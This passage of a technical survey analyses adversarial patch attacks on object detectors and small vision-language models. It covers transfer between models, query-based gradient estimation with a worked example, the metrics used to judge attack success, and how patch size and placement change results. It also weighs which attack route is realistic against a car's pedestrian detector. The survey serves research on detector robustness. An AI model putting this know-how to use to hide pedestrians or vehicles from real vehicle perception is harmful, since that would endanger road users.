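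On INRIA, no unseen detector kept more than 45%. The individual figures are harder to interpret because the results table's heading contradicts the text about which axis shows the detector under attack. According to the text, patches built on YOLO models left Faster R-CNN with 32% to 44%, and patches built on other detectors left YOLOv9 with 15% to 26%. According to the heading, those ranges are 1% to 37% and 0.3% to 33%. The text is more likely to be right, because the heading would mean that the patch built on YOLOv2 worked better on six other detectors than on YOLOv2 itself. Yan and colleagues gave no results for a plain patch, so the figures include any loss caused by covering part of each person.

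### Weak transfer

Thys and colleagues wrote that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, but gave no figure. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, later tested the Thys patch on eight sets of photographs, seven of them taken from cars. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 74.7% with the patch and 82.5% with a patch of random noise.

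The patch did almost as badly against YOLOv2, the detector it was built for, which kept 76.3% (81.7% with noise). On INRIA, the same kind of patch had hidden about three quarters of the people from YOLOv2, so most of the failure came from changing the photographs rather than the detector. Pedestrians in driving images are usually small relative to the picture, and a patch optimised on close-up figures loses its effect.

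Cao and colleagues designed their attack, P³A, to address this problem. It also uses YOLOv2 and the INRIA photographs, but half the time it pads a training image so that people take up a smaller share of the picture. Its loss multiplies a box's confidence by its overlap with the real person. It also borrows from T-SEA, a 2023 attack that randomly disturbs the layers of a single surrogate model and blanks out parts of the patch during optimisation, which gives some of the benefit of using several surrogates. In the same test, P³A left Faster R-CNN with 27.0%, compared with 53.4% for T-SEA. A patch trained on YOLOv2 can therefore transfer well to Faster R-CNN, as *Making an Invisibility Cloak* had also found with a patch trained on 10,000 varied COCO photographs.

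Newer detectors may be harder to fool. Huang, Ren and colleagues (*AdvSerial*, 2026) put patterned clothes on simulated pedestrians and viewed them from above, as a roadside camera would. They compared seven earlier patterns, all built on YOLOv2. Six of these fooled YOLOv2 in 40% to 69% of cases, compared with 13% to 17% for plain or random patterns, so they still had some effect from this angle. But YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 detected 92% to 98% of the pedestrians wearing them. Huang and colleagues' own pattern lowered the detection rate to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but only to 92% on YOLOv12.

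The reported success rates against Faster R-CNN conflict. One comparison gives 79% for a pattern built on YOLOv2, but the same paper's section on transfer gives a maximum of 30% for patterns built on any YOLO model.

The weakest results come from patches that nobody designed for detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten patches that other researchers had optimised against three image classifiers. The patches reduced the accuracy of one of these classifiers, ResNet-18, from 76.1% to 29.8%, but reduced mAP on YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 by only 3.0 to 4.4 points. Kumar and Agarwal presented this as transfer from classification to detection, but they used no control patch, so covering part of the image could explain the whole drop in mAP. When they added camera-like noise, the losses were much larger, and YOLOv8's mAP fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They did not report the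 effect of the noise alone on the detectors, so the extra loss is not evidence that the patches became more effective.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can query the target model doesn't need to guess which surrogate resembles it, but each query returns only a value of the loss, and the attacker needs its gradient. Natural evolution strategies, which Ilyas and colleagues used against classifiers in 2018, estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at many inputs close to the current one.

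Let z be the numbers that the attacker controls, such as the patch's pixels, and let L(z) be the loss calculated from the target's scores. Instead of L itself, the attacker lowers its average over random points around z:

J(z) = E[ L(z + σε) ]

Each entry of ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets how far the points spread. Writing u for z + σε, the average is an integral over the probability density p(u), a bell curve centred on z:

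J(z) = ∫ L(u) p(u) du

Now z appears only in p, which has a known formula. The derivative of p(u) with respect to z is p(u)·(u − z)/σ², and u − z equals σε, so

∇J(z) = E[ L(z + σε)·ε ] / σ

This contains values of L but no derivative of L. With n random samples, the estimate is

g = (1/nσ) · Σ L(z + σε_i)·ε_i

and the attacker moves from z to z − αg, where α is the step size. In effect, each random direction gets a weight equal to the loss found there, and the step goes the opposite way.

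Take a patch with just two adjustable numbers, currently z = (0, 0), for which the detector's confidence in a person is 0.80. Let σ be 0.1, and suppose that three queries give these results:

| Direction ε | Point queried | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.78 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.83 |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.79 |

The weighted directions add up to (0.78 − 0.79, 0.83 − 0.79) = (−0.01, 0.04). Dividing by nσ = 0.3 gives g = (−0.033, 0.133). With α = 1, the new point is (0.033, −0.133). The confidences fit a linear function with gradient (−0.2, 0.3), so the estimate g has the right signs but is too small. Under that function, the step lowers confidence to about 0.75.

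The three directions were chosen to cancel out. With only the first two, the estimate would be (3.9, 4.15). The first number has the wrong sign because the confidence of about 0.8 common to both queries outweighs the small difference between them. Random directions cancel only on average, so the method needs many samples. A common remedy is to query in pairs, at z + σε and z − σε, so that the shared confidence cancels.

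### Patch of Invisibility

An attacker needs more samples for a good estimate when there are more numbers to adjust, and a colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Lapid and colleagues instead searched the 120 input numbers of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs. They evaluated 50 to 110 trial patches in each round and clipped the generator's inputs to keep the patches looking natural. The loss combined the detector's confidence in detecting people with a smoothness penalty and a term that rewarded resemblance to a chosen kind of object.

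Each attack was allowed 110,000 queries, or 110 trial patches in each of 1,000 rounds. This total counts each trial patch as one query, but the method's formula averages the loss over a set of photographs, so the number of images sent to the detector could be much larger.

They tested the patches on edited INRIA photographs, with each patch scaled to 25% of the person's box. The table gives average precision for people, using the best result from several settings where there was more than one:

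| Detector | No patch | Lapid and colleagues | Same kind of estimate, applied to pixels | White-box attack by Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 77.7% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 77.9% | 11.3% |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 71.8% | 25.6% |
| SSD | 72.4% | 37.2% | 67.2% | 43.7% |
| DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 87.7% | 85.9% |

Searching the generator's inputs worked far better than searching pixels with the same budget. However, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* successfully uses pixel-based estimates in an attack that also chooses the patch's position and size.

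The table published by Lapid and colleagues contradicts their claim that their query attack beat both of the white-box attacks they tested on YOLOv5s and SSD. On YOLOv5s, the attack by Thys and colleagues was stronger, and on SSD, the other white-box attack reached 35.9%. The query attack beat both only on DETR, by a wide margin. Gradients give an attacker strictly more information than scores, so the white-box attacks, which ran with their default settings, were probably poorly suited to DETR.

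### Which route is realistic against a car?

Lapid and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs confidence scores, and pointed out that many online image-recognition services supply them. Cars seldom supply these scores. At most, the driver may see an icon when the car detects a pedestrian or a sign, which reveals the final decision but not the score.

Final decisions are much less informative. In the worked example, confidences of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79 are all well above a typical threshold, so the detector would return "person" for every query. The three losses would be identical and the estimated gradient would be zero. The attacker could recover a graded signal by trying each patch on, say, 100 scenes and counting how often the detector found the person, but that would multiply the number of queries by 100.

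Even with scores, 110,000 trials would be impractical on a road, since at one trial a minute they would take 76 days without a break. Cao and colleagues add that heavy querying is expensive and tends to raise alarms. Alarms are a concern mainly with online services, since someone who owns a car of the same model can test it in private.

Transfer is therefore the more realistic method against a car. Jia and colleagues used it when they built patches on YOLOv5 and tested them against a production car. An attacker could also combine the two methods by building several patches on surrogate models, then using a few trials on a real car to pick the best.

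The published transfer rates may still overstate how well this approach works. In many of these experiments, the surrogate and target were both trained on COCO, whereas a carmaker's detector may have been trained on private data, with different classes and a different camera. Cao and colleagues came closer to this situation by using photographs taken from cars. Their YOLOv2-built patch reduced the average mAP of seven unseen detectors to 37.4%, compared with 52.2% for T-SEA, but those detectors were also public models.

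## What counts as a successful attack?

Papers on adversarial patches often report an "attack success rate", but the term has no fixed meaning. It can be the share of objects that a detector no longer finds, the share of video frames in which it misses a particular object, or the share of images in which it misses at least one person. Other papers report only the drop in mean average precision (mAP). A patch can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

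### Objects, frames and unbroken runs

For edited photographs, a common measure is the share of previously detected objects that vanish. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, give a formal version. They run the detector on the clean image and again on the attacked one. An object has vanished if no box from the second run overlaps its original box with an IoU of at least a chosen threshold:

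ASR = (detected objects that vanish under attack) / (objects detected in the clean images)

This formula ignores class labels, so a stop sign that the detector still boxes but now labels as an umbrella does not count as vanished. Chow and colleagues count such cases separately, as mislabelling. For appearing attacks, they count the images in which the detector reports more objects than it did before the attack. If an attack hides one real car and adds a false one, the total stays the same and the image does not count.

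With video, researchers usually report the share of frames in which the attack works, as Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did. The result depends on how many frames are filmed at each distance. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. A video covering these two ranges would give about 84% if three quarters of its frames came from the farther range, but about 75% if three quarters came from the nearer one.

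Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, argue against reporting attack success as a single average. They took photographs from many positions of printed patches designed to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. The patches worked in 45% of the photographs overall, but in only 0.2% of those taken from less than a metre away at an angle above 45 degrees. A simulation that pasted the patch onto images gave a similar overall rate, 52%, but predicted 60% for the steep close-up views.

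A per-frame success rate also leaves out the order of the misses. Suppose one patch hides a pedestrian from the detector in every other frame of a 100-frame video, and another hides the pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames and no others. The first patch has a success rate of 50% and the second 30%, but at 30 frames per second, only the second patch hides the pedestrian for one continuous second.

Cao and colleagues therefore measured the longest unbroken run of misses. They filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a printed patch on their chest. Their P³A patch hid the person from YOLOv4-tiny for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, in which the car would travel about 4.5 metres. Three older patches hid them for between 5 and 12 frames. When the person held blank paper, the detector found them reliably, with confidence above 0.9. However, a single detection in the middle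 of a run can halve its length, and Cao and colleagues gave one figure per patch, with no spread over repeated approaches. The longest run also does not show whether the person was 20 metres away or 2 when the detector missed them.

### Human labels or the detector's own boxes

Before counting misses, researchers have to decide which objects are present. If they use human labels, every object that the detector would have missed anyway counts as a success for the attack. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, tested Faster R-CNN on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The detector missed 44.9% of the labelled objects under a patch attack and 43.7% without the attack.

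The alternative is to treat the detector's own boxes on the clean images as correct, as Thys and colleagues and Cao and colleagues did. This excludes objects that the detector never found, but it also hides differences between detectors. Suppose one detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians in clean images and 57 under attack, while another finds 60 in clean images and 36 under attack. Both lose 40% of the pedestrians they had found, but the first now misses 43 and the second 64. Another problem is that a patch counts as successful if it corrects a false alarm, such as a lamp post that the detector mistook for a pedestrian in the clean image.

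### Separating covering from fooling

As the first section explained, a detector may miss a partly covered object whatever the pattern on the patch, and this effect can be large. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) pasted patches onto faces and counted how many the detector still found at a strict confidence threshold of 0.99. On the easiest set of photographs, a patch of random noise cut recall from 73.4% to 54.9%, so the detector missed about a quarter of the faces it had found without a patch. An optimised patch of the same size cut recall to 2.7%, so the pattern mattered far more than the covering alone.

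Researchers have used controls in several ways. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) uses a white patch when calculating success, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares optimised patches with control patches to rule out covering the vehicle as the main cause. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) accepts a result only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.3 higher with a random-noise patch than with the adversarial one. Mislabelling also needs a control, because a detector may mislabel an object without any patch. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), YOLOv2 often reported a bottle when the target was a green vase, even with no patch present.

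Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without a patch, measured in the same views, and call the difference "attack gain". This removes misses caused by a difficult angle or distance, but not those caused by covering, since the comparison images have no patch at all. Subtracting the failure rate with a plain patch deals with both. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, object that this can make an attack look too weak when the plain patch already causes many misses. They instead test the adversarial patch only on images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey patch of the same size:

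conditional success rate = (people found with the grey patch but missed with the adversarial one) / (people found with the grey patch)

Suppose that a set of photographs shows 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 90 of them in the clean images. With a grey patch on each person, it finds 70 of those 90. With the adversarial patch, it finds 28 of those 70 and nobody else. This one experiment gives five different figures:

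| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pedestrians missed | 72/100 | 72% |
| Attack gain (misses without a patch subtracted) | 72% − 10% | 62% |
| Raw success (share of detected people who vanish) | 62/90 | 69% |
| Raw success minus the grey-patch loss | 62/90 − 20/90 | 47% |
| Conditional success | 42/70 | 60% |

The last two rows both count the 42 people whom the detector found behind the grey patch but missed behind the adversarial one. Subtraction divides 42 by the 90 people the detector found at first. Conditional success divides 42 by 70, leaving out the 20 people whom the grey patch had already hidden and for whom the adversarial pattern could make no further difference.

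The gap between subtraction and conditional success widens as the patch covers more. If the grey patch hid 80 of the 90 people and the adversarial patch hid all 90, subtraction would give 11% and conditional success 100%. But the 100% would be based on only 10 people, probably the easiest to see. Subtraction suits questions about the share of detected people who vanish because of the pattern, and conditional success suits questions about how often the pattern hides people whom covering alone does not. Raw success still matters for safety, because a pedestrian the detector misses is in the same danger whether the pattern or the covering caused the miss.

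### Eleven models under one measure

Liang and colleagues used conditional success to compare six detectors with five vision-language models. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request, such as "detect all people", and outputs text, which can include box coordinates. Three of the detectors also accept written descriptions of what to look for. All five vision-language models were small enough to use in robots or vehicles.

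The researchers built a separate white-box patch for each model, using 1,324 photographs that each showed one person. They pasted each patch onto the centre of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. They tested the patches digitally on 331 other photographs from the same sources and on 999 images from Waymo's driving dataset, which they had not used to build the patches.

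They also split the failures into three kinds. The model might return no box, a box that fits the patch instead of the person, or a box that fits neither. A box fitted if its IoU was at least 0.5. The table gives percentages of the people whom each model found behind the grey patch:

| Model | Conditional success | No box | Box on patch | Other wrong box | Conditional success on Waymo images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
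| *Detectors with fixed classes* | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| *Detectors that accept descriptions* | | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| *Vision-language models* | | | | | |
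| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B failed more often than two of the six detectors, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not reliably make a system safer.

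Liang and colleagues attribute the differences among the vision-language models to how each model outputs a box. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special token. The patch makes that token less likely, and no box appears without the token. The other three output coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they recognize the person, so the patch can only move the box.

The low rates for these three models may partly reflect an attack that does not suit them. Liang and colleagues tried only to suppress the box, and an attacker who tried to shift the coordinates might do better. The results also depend on the wording of the request. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate of all, at 9.2%, but its rate rose to between 20% and 43% when the researchers rephrased the request and kept the same patch. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, rephrasing cut the rate from 14.3% to about 2%.

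Conditional success is also measured on a different set of images for each model. InternVL3-2B found the person behind the grey patch in 305 of the 999 Waymo images, so its 35.4% conditional success rate applies only to those 305.

### Confidence and overlap thresholds

The same study shows how much a success rate can depend on the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues counted a box from Grounding DINO Tiny only if its confidence was at least 0.3, which gave the 63.6% in the table. At a threshold of 0.1, the same patch succeeded in 4.5% of cases, and at 0.4 in 81.2%. The patch lowered the boxes' confidence scores without removing the boxes, so whether the person counted as detected depended on the threshold. YOLO11s was less sensitive to the threshold, with success rates ranging from 67.2% at 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7.

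A fair test would use the threshold at which the detector will run in practice. This is hard to do, because a carmaker may use a low threshold and filter out the extra false alarms later. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* also measures how far a patch lowers the objectness score, which shows the strength of the effect but not whether the detector still detects the object.

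The IoU threshold matters most for models that always return a box. Qwen3-VL-2B returned a box every time, and the success rate against it rose from 20.1% to 95.6% when Liang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The rate against InternVL3-2B rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because in most of its failures it returned no box to measure.

For appearing attacks, a low threshold makes success easier. *DisPatch* (2025) follows a rule from APRICOT, a benchmark of photographs of printed patches, under which an attack succeeds if the detector reports at least one false box with confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. A box with ten times the patch's area can meet the IoU condition if it contains the whole patch.

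### Why AP can fall while the detector still finds the object

AP can count a pedestrian as missed even when the detector has placed boxes on them. For example, a pedestrian's correct box might be 100 pixels wide and 250 tall. Under attack, the detector might return one box around the head and shoulders, 60 pixels tall, and another around the legs, 120 pixels tall, both the full width of the person. Their IoUs with the correct box would be 0.24 and 0.48, both below the required 0.5, so AP would count two false positives and a missed pedestrian. The share of vanished objects has the same flaw, because it also requires a box with sufficient overlap. Cao and colleagues show several photographs in which a T-SEA patch cut mAP almost to zero, although the detector had placed at least one box on every person.

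AP also falls when a patch adds false boxes elsewhere. In Feng and colleagues' test, the attack cut mAP from 44.7% to 19.3%, but the detector still found 51.6% of objects, down from 52.7%. False boxes per image rose from 0.8 to 7.2. A reader who saw only the mAP might conclude that the patch had hidden more than half of the objects. To separate these effects, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which concerns radar images, reports the share of missed objects and the number of false positives per image alongside mAP.

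AP can also understate an attack's effect. Yang and colleagues point out that AP depends on the ranking of the boxes, not on their scores. Suppose a patch halves every confidence score in the first section's example of five boxes and four pedestrians. The highest score drops from 0.95 to 0.475, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now reports no pedestrians. But the order of the boxes has not changed, so AP is still 0.69 if the calculation includes low-scoring boxes.

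*Making an Invisibility Cloak* counts an attack on a person as fully successful if the detector returns no box for them, and as partially successful if the box covers less than half of the person.

### P³A and the stricter count

Cao and colleagues used a stricter test for whether a person is hidden. Their "practical attack success rate" (PASR) treats a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's original box, because in their view a car would still slow down for a box around part of a pedestrian. An image counts as a success if the patch hides at least one person in it. They count by image because missing one pedestrian is enough to cause a collision.

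The researchers compared 14 attacks, including their own, and a patch of random noise. The table shows some of the results for Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight sets of photographs. All four attacks in the table used patches built on YOLOv2.

| Patch | mAP | Vanished objects (IoU below 0.5) | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.7% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
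| AdvTshirt | 62.9% | 36.5% | 44.9% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P³A | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

T-SEA was the second strongest of the 14 attacks by mAP but the weakest by PASR, only three points above random noise. P³A came first on both measures, but it led AdvTshirt, a patch designed for clothing, by 36 points of mAP and less than 3 points of PASR. Cao and colleagues compared P³A with T-SEA on the INRIA photographs using eight different surrogates. P³A gave the lower mAP with all eight, but T-SEA had the higher PASR with two of them.

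PASR's test for each person is stricter than the usual one, but counting by image pushes the rate up. If a photograph shows ten people and each has a 3% chance of vanishing, the chance that at least one vanishes is 26%. This probably explains why random noise scored 23.1%, and why PASR was higher than the share of vanished objects for 12 of the 14 attacks. PASR can also miss successes in a crowd, because an undetected pedestrian still counts as found if the box of a detected pedestrian overlaps theirs.

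Unlike Cao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues argue that a wrong box is more dangerous than no box, because the rest of the system will rely on it. For example, a box around the patch is smaller than the person, so a system that estimates distance from box size will place the person too far away. PASR would count this box as a detection, since the patch is on the person's body.

Liang and colleagues add that a system can detect when the model returns no box. This works in their experiment, where every image contained exactly one person, but on a road, returning no box is also correct when nobody is there. Their broad category of other wrong boxes includes both a box covering the upper 45% of a person, which might well make a car brake, and a box on an empty stretch of pavement, which would not help the pedestrian.

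## How does success change with the size of the patch?

Larger patches work better in almost every published test, but researchers measure size in different ways. Some report the patch's width in pixels or centimetres, and others report how much of the image or the object it covers. A patch can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

### Pixels, shares and centimetres

The width of a patch in a camera's image follows the pinhole relation, provided that the patch faces the camera:

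width in pixels = focal length × real width ÷ distance

The focal length here is in pixels, which combines the magnification of the lens with the spacing of the sensor's pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 40 cm wide spans 1,000 × 0.4 ÷ 10 = 40 pixels at 10 metres, and 10 pixels at 40 metres. Suppose that a person holds this patch, that the person's box is 60 cm wide and 170 cm tall, and that the camera records frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels:

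| Distance | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of patch in the frame | 80 px | 40 px | 20 px | 10 px |
| Width after shrinking the frame to 640 px across | 27 px | 13 px | 7 px | 3 px |
| Share of the image | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Share of the person's box | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The patch covers the same share of the person's box at every distance because the person and the patch shrink together in the image. A result given only as a share of the object therefore doesn't show whether the camera could pick up the pattern. Many detectors also shrink the frame before processing it, which at 40 metres would leave the whole pattern only three pixels wide.

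Researchers who scale the patch to the object use different rules. For a person's box 100 pixels wide and 250 tall, Liang and colleagues would use a patch half as wide as the shorter side, which is 50 pixels, or 10% of the box's area. Zhang and colleagues set the width as a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal. A fraction of one fifth would give 54 pixels, or 12% of the area. In *DAP* (2023), Guesmi, Ding and colleagues warned that their patch scale of 0.5 corresponds to 0.2 in an earlier paper they compared their results with.

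### Patches that act on the whole scene

In *Suppress with a Patch*, the researchers tried to make YOLOv3 miss every object in an image, wherever the patch was. They compared the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch, N_adv, with the number detected with a white patch of the same size in the same place, N_white:

success = average over images of max(0, 1 − N_adv/N_white)

If the detector finds five objects with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, the image scores 0.8. The square patches ranged from 20 to 140 pixels wide, in images of 416 by 416 pixels. No patch narrower than 60 pixels scored above 50%. At 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the image, success passed 90%, and larger patches raised it only slightly.

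This curve comes from only eight test images. If each image had been scored simply as a success or failure, even eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a true rate as low as 63%. The result at 100 pixels has better support, because a patch of that size, trained and tested at the centre of the image, scored 95% on 5,000 images.

However, moving that patch by one pixel cut its success rate to about 18%. The network's layers sample the image on a fixed grid, so the pattern had probably adapted to its exact alignment with that grid. A patch trained at random positions had a success rate of 72.1% on the 5,000 images, which rose to 73.5% when its position also varied among the images used in each optimisation step. An attacker on a street cannot control the patch's position to the pixel, so 73.5% is a better guide than 95% to what a 100-pixel patch can do.

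The pinhole relation gives a rough estimate of the physical size of such a patch. In the 1,920 by 1,080 frame from the earlier example, 5.8% of the image is a square about 346 pixels wide. To fill that square from 10 metres away, the patch would have to be about 3.5 metres wide. But if success depends on the patch's size in pixels rather than its share of the image, and the detector processes the frame at full resolution, a patch 1 metre wide would be enough. The experiment cannot show whether pixel size or image share matters, because all the images were the same size.

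A patch that doesn't touch its target may need to be even larger. Saha and colleagues, whose corner patch is described in the first section, repeated their attack on YOLOv2 with patches of three sizes. They tuned one set of patterns to individual images. For the other set, they computed a single pattern per class on half of the images and tested it on the rest.

| Patch width (416 px image) | Share of image | mAP, pattern tuned to each image | mAP, one pattern per class |
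|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| 50 px | 1.4% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| 75 px | 3.3% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 100 px | 5.8% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Enlarging the patch from 50 to 100 pixels quadrupled its area. The loss of mAP grew ninefold when the pattern was tuned to each image, and about 50-fold when one pattern was used for a whole class. The loss showed no sign of levelling off at 100 pixels. The effect also varied widely between classes. At 100 pixels, the single pattern cut average precision from 79.3% to 29.7% for aeroplanes, from 75.4% to 65.2% for people, and only from 77.4% to 77.1% for dining tables. At 75 pixels, the single pattern had almost no effect on the detection of people.

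Saha and colleagues also tried the corner patch on square crops from KITTI, a dataset of photographs taken from a car. Average precision fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

### How much of the object a patch must cover

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, measured how large a patch had to be before it worked. They used 1,454 COCO photographs of people who were large in the frame, unobstructed, and found by all four of their detectors. For the older attacks, they started with a small patch on each photograph and enlarged it until the detector returned no "person" box overlapping the target. They reported the success rate under an area limit, which counts an attack as successful only if it fools the detector with a total patch area below the limit. They also reported the average share of the object's area that the patches took up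 when at least 95% of attacks succeeded.

Their own method, LDAP, searches for the patch's position and shape as well as its pattern. It starts with ten rectangles and minimises

L = L_attack + λ₁ · (total area of the rectangles) + λ₂ · L_texture

where L_attack falls as the detector loses the target and L_texture penalises visible changes to the photograph. A rectangle with sharp edges gives no useful gradient for its position, so the software fades each edge out gradually. It also raises λ₁ and λ₂ in every round, which makes area more and more expensive. Some rectangles shrink to nothing along the way.

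The table gives the area needed for 95% success, as a share of the person's box:

| Patches | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in the corner of the image (DPatch) | 96.7% | 97.4% | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| One at the centre of the person | 18.6% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Two, one above the other | 14.7% | 16.6% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Four, one in each quarter of the box | 12.8% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
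| Seven, on the limbs and abdomen | 10.1% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Positions and shapes chosen by LDAP | 9.4% | 9.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

The placement of the patched area can matter as much as its size. When patches could cover at most 10% of the object, the single central patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 6% of photographs and LDAP in 64%. The attacks in the table also use different losses, but the loss explains little of this gap. When Zhu and colleagues kept LDAP's loss and fixed the patch at the centre, it had to cover 17.7% of the object on Faster R-CNN, compared with 9.4% when the position was free. On SSD, however, a single central patch needed less area than two, four or seven separate ones.

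Zhu and colleagues attributed the corner patch's poor results to its inability to affect the detection of a person until it is large enough to reach that person. Saha and colleagues' results show that this is not true in general, because their corner patch affected detection without ever touching its targets. But a loss of 20 points of mAP is still far from 95% success.

The same attacks needed less area on cars in driving videos. LDAP covered 4.7% of the car on Faster R-CNN and 2.8% on YOLOv3, and Zhu and colleagues attributed the smaller area to the videos' low image quality. Moving a car's box sideways, so that the car might seem to be in another lane, took 8.0% on Faster R-CNN and 11.7% on YOLOv3. All these figures are for edited images, each with its own pattern, and the patterns were not designed to work after printing or from other viewpoints. A printed patch that has to work in many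 scenes would probably need to be larger.

When Guesmi and colleagues enlarged a patch on people in the INRIA photographs, YOLOv3-tiny's mAP fell from 59.0% at 0.3 on their size scale to 37.2% at 0.4, 15.4% at 0.5 and 6.5% at 0.6. They pointed out that a larger patch also hides more of the person, but they did not test a plain patch, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from the pattern. The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 may also come from simulated creases in the cloth instead of size, because elsewhere the paper reports the same two figures, 15.4% and 6.5%, as the results with and without creases.

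In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) measured patch size as a share of a car's rear. They attached a 28-inch screen to the back of a parked car and filmed it from 4 metres away, moving the camera through angles up to 60 degrees on either side. They then computed patterns for screens of several sizes and pasted them into the video frames. A patch the size of the real screen, covering 15% of the rear, stopped YOLOv2 from reporting a "car" in over 90% of frames. Smaller patches did much worse, and larger ones only slightly better.

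This measure counts a frame as a success if the detector calls the car a bus or a truck, which would hardly matter to a vehicle behind it. Hoory and colleagues gave no result for a blank screen in the size test. When they displayed a pattern on one real screen instead of pasting it in, the best success rate was 43%. Distance also limits the 15% figure. From 40 metres, the screen would still cover 15% of the car's rear, but it would span a tenth as many pixels as in the test.

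### A patch that grows until it works

An attacker who can query the detector can also search for the smallest patch that works. PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, uses only the detector's scores and builds a separate patch for each image. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a position from a grid. The software predicts how well each position will work from features such as its closeness to a labelled object and the amount of texture there, and it updates these predictions after every round.
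2. Adjust the patch's pixels with natural evolution strategies, the query method described earlier.
3. If confidence has not fallen any further for a set number of rounds, enlarge the patch to the next size and continue from the enlarged pattern.

The attack targets the class that the detector was most confident about in the original image. It succeeds only if the highest confidence for that class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. An attack that lowers the confidence for a person from 0.90 to 0.20 therefore fails, even though a detector with a typical threshold would no longer report the person.

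In the next table, the first three columns of figures show the share of images on which a growing patch had succeeded by the time it reached a given width, as a range over several versions of the attack. The other two columns are for patches whose width was fixed. The listed areas match images of 416 by 416 pixels, in which patches 40, 80 and 160 pixels wide cover 0.9%, 3.7% and 14.8% of the image.

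| Detector | Growing, by 40 px | Growing, by 80 px | Growing, by 160 px | Fixed at 80 px | Fixed at 160 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 20–30% | 43–50% | 65–70% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50–60% | 70–80% | 86–87% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS | not given | 40–42% | about 60% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

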